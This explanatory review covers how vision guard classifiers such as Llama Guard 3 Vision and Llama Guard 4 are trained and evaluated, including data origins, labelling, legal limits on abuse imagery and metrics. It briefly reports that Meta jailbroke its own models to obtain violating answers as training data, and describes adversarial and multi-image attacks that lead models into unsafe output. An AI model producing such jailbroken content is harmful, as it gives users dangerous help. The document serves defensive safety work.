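# Generated images and multimodal examples for training vision guard classifiers

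## What a vision guard judges and what it must be trained on

A guard model, or guard, is a classifier that flags harmful inputs to an AI system or harmful outputs from it. A vision guard does this for images. It can screen uploads to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, or screen an image generator's pictures before a user sees them. Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, the company's published description of an open guard, recommends both uses. Early guards handled only text, which Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) gave in *Llama Guard 3 Vision* as their reason for building Meta's first guard for conversations about images.

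What counts as harmful depends on a policy, the written rule that defines a violation in each harm category. *OmniGuard* (2025) defines a guard as a model that assesses whether content complies with a safety policy. A war photograph of an open wound may violate a children's app's policy but comply with a news archive's. Some guards output "safe" or "unsafe" and a list of the categories violated, while others return a probability and let the user set the cut-off. Developers usually start from a general vision-language model and train it further on labelled examples, so what the guard flags as a violation depends largely on those examples.

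### The image, the prompt and the response

The same image can be part of a harmless request or a harmful one, depending on its caption. A photograph of a kitchen knife on a chopping board is harmless under any ordinary policy, and it is still harmless when a user uploads it with the caption "How do I sharpen this?" If another user uploads the same file with the caption "How do I use this on my flatmate without the neighbours hearing?", a guard that reads the caption should flag the request.

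Whether the assistant's answer is harmful is a separate question from whether the request is. If the assistant refuses the second user, the request is harmful but the answer is safe. An innocent question about sharpening could also get a harmful answer, such as advice to test the edge by pressing a thumb along it.

| User's text with the knife photograph | Assistant's answer | Image alone | Image with text | Answer |
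|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I sharpen this? | Explains how to use a whetstone | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| How do I sharpen this? | Recommends pressing a thumb along the edge | Safe | Safe | Harmful |
| How do I use this on my flatmate? | Refuses | Safe | Harmful | Safe |
| How do I use this on my flatmate? | Gives instructions | Safe | Harmful | Harmful |

The last three columns correspond to image classification, prompt classification and response classification. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write the inputs as *I*, (*I*, *q*) and (*I*, *q*, *a*), where *I* is an image, *q* is a question and *a* is an answer. In response classification, the guard receives all three but must judge only the answer, using the image and question as context.

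A label for one target can't serve as a label for another. A prompt classifier trained on the image column above would learn to mark the threat to the flatmate as safe. Complete labels are scarce. Wang and colleagues compared eight earlier datasets and found none that gave absolute safety labels for the image, the request and the response together.

The targets also differ in difficulty. Chi and colleagues give the example of a user who sends a picture of several objects and asks "how do I buy this". If one of the objects is illegal to sell, the prompt alone doesn't show whether the request is harmful. The assistant's answer usually does, because it has to pick an object, so they recommend response classification for such cases. *ProGuard* (2025) observes that sexual exposure turns up mostly in pictures and malicious deception mostly in text, so an image-only guard is far better suited to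 detecting nudity than fraud. Harm can also come from words printed inside the picture, or arise only when a harmless picture is paired with a harmless sentence.

### Four parts, each with its own origin

A full training example has an image, a prompt, a response and a label, though image classification needs only the image and the label. People or machines can make any of the four. The image may be a photograph or the output of an image generation model. The prompt may come from a paid writer or a vision-language model. The response normally comes from a model, because the guard will have to judge models' answers, though a person could write one. The label may come from an annotator or from a larger model that applied the policy.

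Each of the four parts has two possible origins, so the phrase "synthetic data" could describe fifteen of the sixteen combinations. Chi and colleagues paired images with human-written prompts, generated the responses with Meta's own models, and took labels partly from people and partly from a large language model. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), Google's technical report on its image guard, describes a training set in which many of the images were generated and a model labeled both the generated and the real ones. Wang and colleagues added machine-written questions and answers to a mix of web photographs and generated images. All three used synthetic data, but that term alone doesn't show whether a guard was trained on any real photographs.

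The distinction matters because generated images, prompts and labels fail in different ways. A generated image may have a gloss or composition that no phone camera produces. A machine-written prompt may be more grammatical and more explicit than what people type. A machine-made label can contain the labelling model's mistakes, whether the picture is real or generated.

### Three ways to get images

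Developers can commission images or collect them deliberately, filter them out of the web, or generate them.

Commissioning images gives the most control over content and rights, but it is limited to what can be staged, such as a man holding a gun, and cannot supply images of a real stabbing. Researchers therefore often collect from existing datasets and inherit their licences. *HarmTrace* (2026) draws its meme collection from four public research datasets. Where the original terms forbid redistribution, the planned release includes only annotations, source identifiers and processing code. Anyone who wants to train on such a release must retrieve the images again, and some may no longer be available.

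The web has an enormous number of real pictures, with all the bad lighting and odd framing that a deployed guard will encounter, but not in useful proportions. Wang and colleagues found many harmful or rare scenarios too infrequent on the web for systematic coverage, even from a pool of more than 200 million images. They also excluded candidates that appeared to show minors, identifiable faces, visible watermarks or clear privacy and ownership problems. These exclusions are reasonable, but they remove examples the guard could have learned from, because real photographs of fights, arrests and injuries tend to show recognisable people.

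A developer who lacks real examples can try to generate them from descriptions, but the companies behind image generators have worked hard to block the harmful scenes a guard needs to learn. The *ShieldGemma 2* report lists the usual methods: curating the generator's training images, banning or modifying unsafe prompts, and steering generation away from harmful concepts. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) shows that such safeguards can be hard to notice. One of its two methods alters the problematic words in a prompt, the other appends a suffix that pushes the result towards safety, and neither changes the generator itself.

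Softened images are a worse problem than refusals when building a dataset. Suppose the prompt describes a bloody street fight and the generator returns two men shouting. If the pipeline copies its label from the prompt, the training set will contain a harmless argument labeled as violence. A person or another model therefore has to check the generated image itself.

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured how unsafe images in a generator's training data affect its output. They trained the same text-to-image model on collections that differed in size and in their share of unsafe images, from none to 9.6%, and checked 10,000 generations from each with four safety classifiers. The share of unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 26.4%, but only under adversarial prompts. Getting one unsafe picture therefore took about six generations from the cleanest model and about four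 from the most contaminated one. Even when the researchers removed every training image that any of four judges had flagged, 13.6% of the output was unsafe.

### Illegal images and the people who have to look

None of the three routes is available for child sexual abuse material. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet states that creating, possessing or distributing such images is illegal, including AI-generated ones. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) explains that in England and Wales, a 1978 statute covers photorealistic generated images as "pseudo photographs", and a 2009 statute covers cartoons and other non-realistic pictures. US federal law is narrower for wholly synthetic images. After a 2002 Supreme Court decision, it covers them when they are obscene or depict an actual, identifiable child.

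In practice, the narrower American rule leaves guard developers few options. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) describes who may do what with this material, mainly from a US perspective. AI developers generally may not access it or train on it. Reporting hotlines may hold it and train on it, but only law enforcement may generate it. Developers can obtain hashes, digital fingerprints that identify copies of known files, but a hash can't teach a classifier to recognise a new picture. In certain cases they may also extract embeddings, which are numerical summaries, from material detected on their own platforms and train a detector on those.

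The UK's 2026 Act creates a testing defence for approved organisations. Mai and colleagues report that it is not yet operational and that the United States has no equivalent. The defence's stated purpose is to find out what image generators can produce, which is different from permitting organisations to build a training set for a guard.

A guard can list child sexual exploitation among its categories, as Llama Guard 3 Vision does, even though its developer has had to teach the visual side of that category with substitutes for the real material. Google filtered such material out of ShieldGemma 2's training data. Outsiders can't easily check how well the substitutes work. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues note in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, the companion page to their paper, that most organisations lack access to the material and that no public benchmark exists.

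Legal but horrible images raise a different problem, which is that people have to look at them. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 commercial content moderators at one company. About a quarter scored in the moderate-to-severe range for psychological distress, and those who encountered distressing content daily had more distress and secondary trauma than those who encountered it less often. A one-off survey can't prove that the exposure caused the distress, and moderators aren't dataset annotators, but the work is similar enough to be a concern.

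Known protections include blurring images and showing them in greyscale. Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Locating Risk*, interviewed 23 people who design crowdsourced tasks of this kind and found no shared standard for warning workers. Many thought that warnings somewhat reduced data quality. For *Malicious Image Analysis via Vision-Language Segmentation Fusion* (2025), the research team did all the annotation itself, with limits on exposure time, scheduled breaks and regular mental health check-ins. The team acknowledged that a small group of insiders may bring its own idea of what is unsafe.

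Using generated images avoids the need for photographs of real victims, but the images can still distress the people who view them. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes how red-teamers, who probe AI systems for failures, repeatedly coax disturbing content out of a model and document it. Machine labelling reduces this exposure more directly than generated images do, which partly explains its appeal despite the errors it introduces.

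### Harmless images that look harmful

A developer who has gathered 50,000 violent pictures still needs safe ones to train a classifier. If the safe pictures all show beaches and birthday cakes, the classifier can separate the two sets by looking for red liquid or a blade. It will then flag surgery, butchers' counters, Halloween costumes and kitchen knives. It can learn the distinction the policy draws only if some of the safe pictures also contain red liquid or blades. These pictures are one kind of borderline example, which is an example close to the policy's line that a classifier easily gets wrong. The other kind is a picture that looks mild but breaks the policy.

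Safe examples to contrast with unsafe ones are hard to find. In four of the eight datasets that Wang and colleagues compared, all the labelled requests were unsafe. Image generators are also an unreliable source, because their safety filters can block harmless prompts. *OVERT* (2025) collects harmless prompts that image generators are likely to refuse because they resemble harmful ones, and pairs them with related unsafe prompts. Such pairs are close to what a guard needs, provided that an image generator will produce images for both prompts.

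### Counting hits and misses

Tests of guards often use four measures, which can all be defined with one hypothetical example. In this example, the test set has 100 harmful items and 900 safe ones, and the guard flags 125 items.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right: 80 of 125, or 64%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard catches: 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of safe items that it wrongly flags: 45 of 900, or 5%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

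F1 = 2 × (0.64 × 0.80) / (0.64 + 0.80) ≈ 0.71

F1 is hard to inflate by maximising only precision or recall, because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two. A guard that flagged all 1,000 items would have 100% recall and 10% precision, which average to 55%, but its F1 would be 18%. The test set must include safe items for this to work, because a guard that flags everything would have a perfect F1 on a set with only harmful items.

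Precision and F1 also change with the mix of items, even when the guard stays the same. If the 100 harmful items are among 9,900 safe ones, which is probably closer to ordinary traffic, a 5% false positive rate produces 495 wrong flags. Recall is still 80%, but precision drops to 14%. If a guard returns a score, its user can also change the cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more harmful items but usually also flags more safe ones.

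The false positive rate can also mislead when most of the safe items are easy to judge. Suppose that 90 of the 900 safe items were lookalikes, the other 810 were landscapes and pets, and all 45 wrong flags fell on the lookalikes. The guard would be wrong about half of the lookalikes, but its false positive rate would still be 5%.

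## Llama Guard 3 Vision and its human-written prompts paired with images

In November 2024, Meta published a paper on Llama Guard 3 Vision, a guard that takes images as input. Chi and colleagues started from an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision, a general vision-language model, and trained it further to classify prompts and responses. The guard uses 13 harm categories, ranging from violent crimes to false information about how to vote, from a taxonomy by MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks.

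The paper describes the data in two paragraphs. They explain who wrote the prompts and answers but give almost no information about the images.

### Who wrote and labelled the text

The training data for Llama Guard 3 Vision pairs human-written prompts with images. Meta's in-house Llama models generated the answers, some benign and some violating. Models with safety training tend to refuse harmful requests, so the team used jailbreaking techniques, which bypass that training, to get the violating answers.

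Suppose an annotator pairs a photograph of a locked bicycle with the question "How do I get through this before the owner comes back?" One Llama model refuses, and a jailbroken one recommends a tool. The team now has one unsafe prompt, one safe response and one unsafe response. Reusing prompts this way could explain why there are 40,034 examples for response classification and only 22,500 for prompt classification. Chi and colleagues don't say how many answers they generated for each prompt.

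Either a person or Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest language model, labelled each example. The paper doesn't say how many each labelled, which matters most for the prompts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that prompts were much harder to label than responses, for both people and models, and that human labels were slightly better, especially on borderline prompts. If the 405B model labelled most of the prompts in the vision dataset, the errors are probably concentrated in the borderline prompts, which the guard most needs to learn to classify.

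It is also unclear whether the 405B model was given the images. The name refers to a language model, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also describes a version with a vision module, and Chi and colleagues don't specify which they used. A text-only model would have had to label the bicycle question without the image that shows what "this" refers to.

### Images of unknown origin

Chi and colleagues don't say where the images came from, and they don't report using any generated ones. They call the prompts "human-created" but don't describe the images that way, so the images could have come from stock photographs, public datasets, screenshots or an image generator. They also don't mention text inside the images. They say the prompt-image pairs are diverse and span all 13 categories, but they give no count for any category.

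It is also unknown whether the annotators started with the image or the question. If they received random images, such as street scenes, and wrote harmful questions about them, the dataset would contain mostly ordinary pictures that become part of a harmful request through the text. If they started with harmful questions and searched for matching pictures, it would contain more pictures of weapons and drugs.

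Meta was more open about its general vision model from the same period. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how the team grouped large image datasets into clusters, sampled evenly from each cluster and had annotators write conversations about the sampled images. The team also turned text and tables into synthetic images. Nothing connects either practice to the guard, but the second shows that Meta was already training vision models on some machine-made pictures. The guard paper doesn't mention generated images, but that is therefore weak evidence that the guard was trained only on photographs.

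A stronger clue is that Meta's usage documentation, *Llama Guard 3*, states that the model does not support evaluating AI-generated images. This would make sense if the training set had few or no such images. But Meta gives no reason, and it could equally be that Meta had never tested the model on them.

The restriction rules out using this guard to check an image generator's output. It also complicates screening uploads, because users can upload generated pictures without saying so. The developer would need a separate detector to find out which pictures the guard supports.

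The size of the images that the guard processes is uncertain because the paper and Meta's *Llama Guard 3-11B-vision Model Card* give different figures. According to the paper, the vision encoder, the part of the model that processes images, rescales each picture into four chunks of 560 by 560 pixels. The card gives a single size of 224 by 224. The four chunks together have 25 times as many pixels, which could determine whether a small object in the background is recognisable. The card also leaves out the dataset sizes and the placeholder images that the team attached to text-only examples.

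### Naming a person in a picture

One rule in the policy is specific to images. Chi and colleagues extended the privacy category, which for text covers responses that contain sensitive, nonpublic personal information, to include identifying a real person from any visual clue. If a user uploads a picture of someone and asks "What makes her famous?", the guard should flag any answer that tries to identify her.

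The answer counts as unsafe even if the identification is wrong. This makes labelling easier, because the labeller doesn't need to know who is in the picture, only whether the assistant tried to name them. Under this rule, the guard should also flag the correct name of a film star, even though that name is public information. A description of the woman's coat would presumably be safe, since it doesn't identify her.

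This rule is also the best hint about what some of the training pictures show. To teach the rule with realistic examples, the team would have needed pictures of real people, most likely photographs. Wang and colleagues could not easily have built such examples from SafeAtlas-VL, because they excluded identifiable faces from it.

### Text-only examples with dummy images

Chi and colleagues also added text-only examples from the training set of Llama Guard 3, Meta's text guard, and attached a dummy image to each. A dummy image is a placeholder that adds nothing to the example's meaning. They say they added this data to improve performance and robustness, but they don't describe the dummy images or say how many examples had one.

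Other developers use placeholders for at least two reasons, one of which is purely technical. The documentation for NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.datasets.vlm.fake_image* describes a tool that inserts a white 56-by-56-pixel image into text-only samples. When training is spread over many processors, a batch without pictures leaves the vision encoder idle, and the run can hang. The tool prevents this, and it hides the white image from the rest of the model so the model learns nothing from it.

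The other reason is to make a model read the text. *On Domain-Adaptive Post-Training for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that wrote training questions from pictures and captions but largely ignored the captions. The researchers replaced 10% of its training images with blank ones. The quality score of its questions then rose from 32.2 to 36.1 on corrupted pictures and barely changed on intact ones, from 45.0 to 44.7.

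A guard could benefit in a similar way, because a dummy image gives no hint about the label, so the guard has to work it out from the words. But a guard trained on too many such examples could learn to rely on the words even when the picture matters. Chi and colleagues report no comparison of training with and without the dummy images, so the size of either effect is unknown.

The dummy images also make the dataset sizes harder to interpret. The paper gives the final sizes as 22,500 and 40,034 after describing the text-only additions, so both figures probably include those additions. The number of examples with a real picture could be well below the combined total of 62,534.

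The origins of the text-only examples are better documented than those of the images. The oldest come from the first Llama Guard. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) took opening messages from a public dataset of conversations released by Anthropic, had a Llama model write new answers, and asked Meta's in-house red team to label the 13,997 resulting pairs. They also published counts for each category, which were uneven, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about suicide and self-harm.

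Meta added more human-written and machine-written text for Llama Guard 3. *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Meta's model card for the text guard, says this included harmless multilingual prompts that language models are likely to refuse, which were added to reduce false positives. Chi and colleagues don't describe any equivalent borderline examples for images, such as harmless questions about knives or medicines.

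### Dropping and shuffling categories

Every task the guard receives includes a numbered list of the categories it should apply, so that developers can edit the list. To teach the guard to follow the list, Chi and colleagues varied it across training examples. They dropped a random number of the categories that each example did not violate and shuffled the category numbers, changing the correct output to match.

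The bicycle question violates the category for non-violent crimes, which includes theft. It might go through these steps as follows:

| Step | Categories in the list | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | All 13, with Non-Violent Crimes as S2 | unsafe, S2 |
| After dropping | S2 Non-Violent Crimes, S7 Privacy, S10 Hate | unsafe, S2 |
| After shuffling | S2 Hate, S7 Non-Violent Crimes, S10 Privacy | unsafe, S7 |

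Without shuffling, the guard could memorise that theft is "S2" without using the list. Dropping has a weaker effect. The verdict on the bicycle question is "unsafe" in all three rows, so a guard that didn't use the list would still get the verdict right.

Inan and colleagues closed this gap in the first Llama Guard by adding versions of their examples with every violated category removed from the list and the label changed to "safe". The correct output for the bicycle question would be "safe" if the list contained only Privacy and Hate. Chi and colleagues describe their approach as similar to the text guard's but don't list this step. If they left it out, they didn't use their image examples to train the guard to let through harm that a developer had chosen to allow. The guard might then still flag war photographs for a news archive that had deleted the violent crimes category.

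Both steps change only the instructions and the label. They produce more varied text from the same examples but add no new images to the training data.

### Results on Meta's own test

Chi and colleagues evaluated the guard on an internal test set and compared it with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two general-purpose models from OpenAI. They gave both models the taxonomy but no examples.

| Task | Model | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
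|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.891 | 0.623 | 0.052 | 0.733 |
| Prompt | GPT-4o | 0.544 | 0.843 | 0.485 | 0.661 |
| Prompt | GPT-4o mini | 0.488 | 0.943 | 0.681 | 0.643 |
| Response | Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.961 | 0.916 | 0.016 | 0.938 |
| Response | GPT-4o | 0.579 | 0.788 | 0.243 | 0.667 |
| Response | GPT-4o mini | 0.526 | 0.820 | 0.313 | 0.641 |

The guard had the highest F1 on both prompts and responses, but it missed 38% of the harmful prompts. GPT-4o missed only 16% but flagged almost half of the safe prompts, so the guard's lead on prompts comes entirely from raising fewer false alarms. The guard did better on every metric for responses.

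The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI's models, which were not trained on Meta's policy and sometimes refused to classify an item. The team counted each refusal as "unsafe", so refusals on harmless items became false positives and refusals on harmful items became correct flags. The paper doesn't give the number of refusals, so readers can't tell how much of GPT-4o's false positive rate comes from actual misclassifications rather than refusals.

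The test set also contained far more harm than ordinary traffic. The paper doesn't state the proportion, but the other figures determine it. If *h* is the harmful share of the test set, then

precision = (recall × *h*) / (recall × *h* + false positive rate × (1 − *h*))

The guard's figures imply that the harmful share, *h*, is about 41% for prompts and 30% for responses. If only 1% of the items were harmful and the guard's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, precision would fall to about 11% for prompts and 37% for responses.

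Chi and colleagues also break down F1 by category, though only for responses. Indiscriminate weapons, such as nerve gas and nuclear bombs, scored highest at 0.995. The lowest score was 0.698, for child exploitation, followed by specialized advice at 0.764 and sex crimes at 0.797.

The paper doesn't establish why child exploitation scored lowest. Legal barriers to collecting such images could be a reason, but these scores are for judging written answers, which depends less on training on the images. The category may also have had few training examples, or so few test items that a handful of errors would change the score a lot. Without counts for each category, none of these explanations can be ruled out.

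The high scores for defamation (0.967) and elections (0.957) also call for caution. The team warns that both categories may require current factual knowledge and recommends more complex systems where accuracy on them is critical. A good score on a fixed test doesn't show how the guard would handle a rumour that began after its training.

### Why prompts were harder than responses

Chi and colleagues attribute the gap between the two tasks to the ambiguity of prompts that combine text and an image, such as "how do I buy this". In a text conversation the user has to name the object, so the prompt usually contains the information a guard needs. When the image shows several objects, two careful annotators might label the same prompt differently. Some of the guard's apparent misses could therefore reflect debatable labels.

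The text guard's results fit this explanation. On English text, Meta reports a recall of 0.943 for prompts and 0.931 for responses, so without images, prompts were no harder to classify than responses. GPT-4o's results are also compatible with it. Its recall was no lower on image prompts than on responses, but its false positive rate was twice as high. Uncertainty can cause either kind of error, and GPT-4o may have flagged the doubtful cases that Llama Guard 3 Vision let through.

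This doesn't prove that ambiguity caused the gap. The text guard was tested on different data, and the vision guard had little more than half as many training examples for prompts as for responses. Noisier labels on the prompts could also have had the same effect. The paper doesn't report a direct test, which would replace "this" with the object's name and measure how much recall improves.

Response classification may also be easier because it depends less on the picture. Na (2026) argues in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* that the evidence of harm is usually in the response itself. An answer that explains how to cut a bicycle lock is recognisable as harmful without the photograph. Chi and colleagues found that response classification held up better than prompt classification against attacks.

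If a developer relies on response classification for ambiguous requests, the assistant has to write an answer before the guard can classify it, so the developer also pays for the answers that the guard blocks.

### Weaker results on an outside test

Llama Guard 3 Vision scored far lower on both prompts and responses in another group's test than in Meta's internal one. In *GuardReasoner-VL*, Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran the model on 3,282 image-and-text items from SPA-VL, a public safety dataset. Its F1 was 54.86% on prompts and 41.43% on responses, whereas in Meta's test it had done better on responses than on prompts.

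Differences in policy probably explain part of the drop. Meta notes that a guard tends to do better on a test set that follows its own policy, and SPA-VL has different labels and categories. But Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a much smaller general model with no special training as a guard, scored 62.81% on the prompts and 52.84% on the responses with the same unfamiliar labels.

Liu and colleagues also tested the guard on 3,295 images without any text, from five existing collections that include hateful memes. Its F1 was 0.48%, which means it detected almost none of the harmful ones. The text-only guards in the same comparison, which can't process images, scored zero. Na calls the result "a near-total failure", repeating the figure without rerunning the test.

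Meta had warned against using Llama Guard 3 Vision for this task. Chi and colleagues state that the model is not meant to be an image safety classifier, and all the training examples they describe include text. Liu and colleagues observe that guards trained on pairs of text and images generally struggle with images alone. Their own 3B guard, whose training data included images without text, reached 70.93%, but it had the advantage of training on other pictures from the same five collections.

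## Llama Guard 4 and its prompts with several images

Llama Guard 3 Vision accepts only one image per prompt, although many assistants let users upload several. In April 2025 Meta released Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter guard that accepts multiple images and replaces Meta's 8-billion-parameter text guard. It classifies prompts and responses under the same 13 harm categories, plus a text-only category for abuse of tools that run code.

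Meta built Llama Guard 4 from Llama 4 Scout, a general model that takes text and images. Each of Scout's mixture-of-experts layers has one shared expert (a block of the network that handles all input) and sixteen other experts that a router chooses among. Meta deleted the router and the sixteen experts, kept the shared one, and trained what remained as a safety classifier. The model card doesn't include any measurement of how much ability the model lost through the deletion.

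### What Meta discloses about the data

According to a copy of Meta's model card on Hugging Face, Meta started with a blend of training data from Llama Guard 3 8B and Llama Guard 3 Vision, then added multi-image examples, most with two to five images. It also added multilingual text, partly written by expert annotators and partly translated from English. The final mix has roughly three text-only examples for every example with one or more images.

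Meta reused its older vision data for Llama Guard 4, so the questions about where those images came from remain unanswered for this model too. The new multilingual examples probably did little for images. *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Meta's usage documentation, tells developers that any text submitted with an image should be in English.

The 3:1 ratio doesn't give the size of the dataset. If Meta had reused all 62,534 examples from Llama Guard 3 Vision and counted each as multimodal, the new set would have at least 250,000 examples. But a "blend" could include only part of the older data, and some of those examples were text with a dummy image attached, which Meta could have counted as either text-only or multimodal.

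### What a second picture adds

Suppose a user uploads two photographs of the same fridge shelf, taken on Monday and Friday, and asks "What do I need to replace?" The assistant answers "Milk and eggs." The exchange is harmless, but checking the answer requires both photographs, because Friday's shows a nearly empty shelf and only Monday's shows what used to be on it.

An answer's safety can depend on the same kind of comparison. Suppose a user picks a poisonous mushroom in the woods, uploads one photo of it and another of a field guide page showing an edible lookalike, and asks "Is this the same one?" The assistant replies "Yes, you can eat it." Meta's policy prohibits answers that indicate a dangerous object is safe. If the guard receives only the photo of the field guide page, the answer appears correct because the mushroom on that page is edible. The guard needs both photos to detect that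 the user's mushroom is a different, poisonous one.

A developer with a single-image guard could combine the pictures into one, but this can reduce accuracy. In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested models on sets of images that are harmless individually but harmful together, such as scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 75.6% of the harmful sets when it received the images separately and 58.5% when it received them as one composite. It also wrongly flagged more of the safe sets when they were composites.

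*The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) presents a benchmark of 2,676 cases, each with two to four images, in which the harmful intent appears only when the images and the user's instruction are considered together. The researchers tested 19 models and found that, across many of them, those that reasoned better over several images were often easier to lead into unsafe answers.

Meta doesn't say whether any of Llama Guard 4's training examples required comparing images. A prompt with five pictures, one of which shows a bomb, trains a guard to check every picture but not to relate the pictures to each other.

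In the test by Lv and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 caught only 16 of the 287 harmful image sets (5.6%) and wrongly flagged 2 of the 287 safe ones. However, the test used images without text, and image generators produced most of the harmful sets. According to Meta's documentation, the guard isn't designed for image-only classification and doesn't support AI-generated images. The result is therefore weak evidence about how it handles ordinary photographs accompanied by a question. Still, Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller general model with no special training as a guard, caught 45% of the same harmful sets.

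The team then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 2,294 image sets, half of them harmful, and its recall rose to 92%. This suggests that fairly few examples, many of them generated, can teach a guard to connect images. But the training and test data came from the same pipeline. The researchers also generated most of the harmful sets, while they describe the safe ones as collected. If the safe sets contained more photographs, the model could have improved partly by learning to recognise generated images.

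### What Meta leaves out

The chip company NVIDIA also hosts Llama Guard 4 and describes the model in its own *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* (2025). Several of the overview's standard dataset fields are marked "Undisclosed".

| Information | Meta's card on Hugging Face | NVIDIA's page |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of text-only to multimodal examples | About 3:1 | 3:1 |
| Number of training examples | Not given | Not given |
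| Origin of the training images | Not given | Not given |
| Whether any training images were generated | Not given | Not given |
| Who labelled the new training data | Not given | "Human" |
| Origin and labelling of the test data | "In-house", with no further detail | "Undisclosed" |
| Test scores | Given | "Undisclosed" in the field, but given further down |

NVIDIA's answer on labelling is hard to rely on, although it looks like new information. NVIDIA states on the page that it neither owns nor developed the model. Its answer also can't be right for the whole training set if Meta reused the examples that Llama 3.1 405B labelled for Llama Guard 3 Vision. Meta mentions human experts in its model card only as writers of some multilingual data, and NVIDIA may have summarised that loosely.

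The missing details matter most for the multi-image examples, which are the main new image data. Meta could have taken sets of related photographs from real conversations, or combined unrelated pictures from its single-image data. The second method would take much less work, but it would produce few examples like the two fridge photographs. Meta also doesn't say who wrote the accompanying questions and answers.

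The usage documentation doesn't fill these gaps. It describes Llama Guard 4 as Meta's latest safeguard model and refers readers to the model card for technical information. The restriction on AI-generated images carries over from Llama Guard 3 Vision, and Meta again gives no reason for it.

### Results on Meta's in-house test

Meta's card reports results for response classification, averaged over the 13 shared categories with equal weight for each, except in the multilingual row, which averages over seven languages. It also gives the difference from the relevant Llama Guard 3 model. If those differences are in percentage points, subtracting them gives the older models' scores:

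| Test data | Llama Guard 4: recall | False positive rate | F1 | Llama Guard 3, implied: recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | 61% | 65% | 14% | 53% |
| Multilingual text | 43% | 3% | 51% | 45% | 4% | 51% |
| One image | 41% | 9% | 38% | 31% | 9% | 30% |
| Several images | 61% | 9% | 52% | 41% | 10% | 35% |

The older model is Llama Guard 3 8B in the two text rows and Llama Guard 3 Vision in the two image rows. Meta doesn't specify whether the differences are percentage points or relative changes. If they were relative, Llama Guard 3 Vision's recall with one image would be about 37% rather than 31%.

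Llama Guard 4 missed 59% of the harmful answers in conversations with one image but only 39% in conversations with several. This is surprising because extra images should make the task harder. Llama Guard 3 Vision shows the same pattern, even though Meta gave it only the last image of each set, so the multi-image items were probably easier for some other reason, such as more explicit answers.

The improvement over the older guard is more informative. Recall rose by 10 points with one image and 20 with several, as one would expect if seeing all the images helped. But Meta had also trained Llama Guard 4 on conversations in this format, and the two test sets may differ in other ways. Meta didn't report a run in which Llama Guard 4 received only the last image, which would have separated these effects. Meta says its tests mostly used prompts with a few images, most often three.

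The table has no results for prompt classification, the task on which Llama Guard 3 Vision missed 38% of harmful items in its paper's tests. Meta states only that Llama Guard 4 roughly matches or exceeds its predecessors on both tasks. Meta left other companies' guards out of the comparison because they follow different policies.

### Two in-house results for the same guard

Meta has published two very different results for Llama Guard 3 Vision on response classification. In November 2024, Chi and colleagues reported a recall of 0.916, meaning it missed about 8 of every 100 harmful answers. Five months later, the Llama Guard 4 card implied that it missed about 69. The false positive rate also rose from 1.6% to about 9%, and F1 fell from 0.938 to about 0.30. The card doesn't mention the earlier figures.

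Meta averaged the newer scores with equal weight for each category, so a rare category on which the guard does badly counts as much as a common one. The older paper's overall scores don't appear to have been averaged this way, because the plain average of its 13 category F1 scores is 0.876, while its overall F1 is 0.938.

But equal weighting can't explain most of the gap. The lowest category F1 in the older test was 0.698, for child exploitation, and no weighted average can be lower than its lowest component. The same holds for recall, although Chi and colleagues don't report it by category. Since precision can't exceed 1, a given F1 sets a minimum for recall:

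recall ≥ F1 / (2 − F1)

An F1 of 0.698 requires a recall of at least 0.536. Llama Guard 3 Vision therefore caught at least 53% of the harmful answers in every category of the older test, so reweighting those results could not produce 31%.

A different cut-off is also an unlikely explanation, because it would have moved recall and the false positive rate in the same direction, but recall fell and the false positive rate rose. The share of harmful items doesn't explain the gap either. Judging very roughly from the newer averages, 11% of the single-image items were harmful, compared with about 30% in the older test. If the guard had kept its older recall and false positive rate, its F1 would still be about 0.90 with 11% harmful items.

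The most likely remaining explanation is that the two tests differed in their items or labels. The older test may have resembled the guard's training data, with answers from the same jailbroken Llama models and labels from the same process. A guard can do well on such a test by learning patterns specific to that process. Meta may also have made the newer test deliberately hard, for example by including answers that earlier guards had misclassified.

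The policy could also have changed. Chi and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3 Vision to flag any answer that tries to identify a person in a picture, but the Llama Guard 4 card doesn't mention this rule. If Meta dropped it, the flags that the older guard was trained to raise on these answers would count as false positives. This could affect only one category, though, and wouldn't explain why the guard missed so many harmful answers.

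Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations is right because Meta has published neither test set. Meta could settle much of the question by running both guards on both sets and reporting the results by category.

### What outside tests add

*GuardTrace-VL* (2025) independently compared Llama Guard 3 Vision and Llama Guard 4 on 2,000 items, each containing a question with an image, a model's reasoning and its final answer. Llama Guard 4 had an average F1 of 79.6%, compared with 73.3% for Llama Guard 3 Vision, and scored higher in all four parts of the test. Its average lead of 6 points is close to the 8 points Meta reports for single images.

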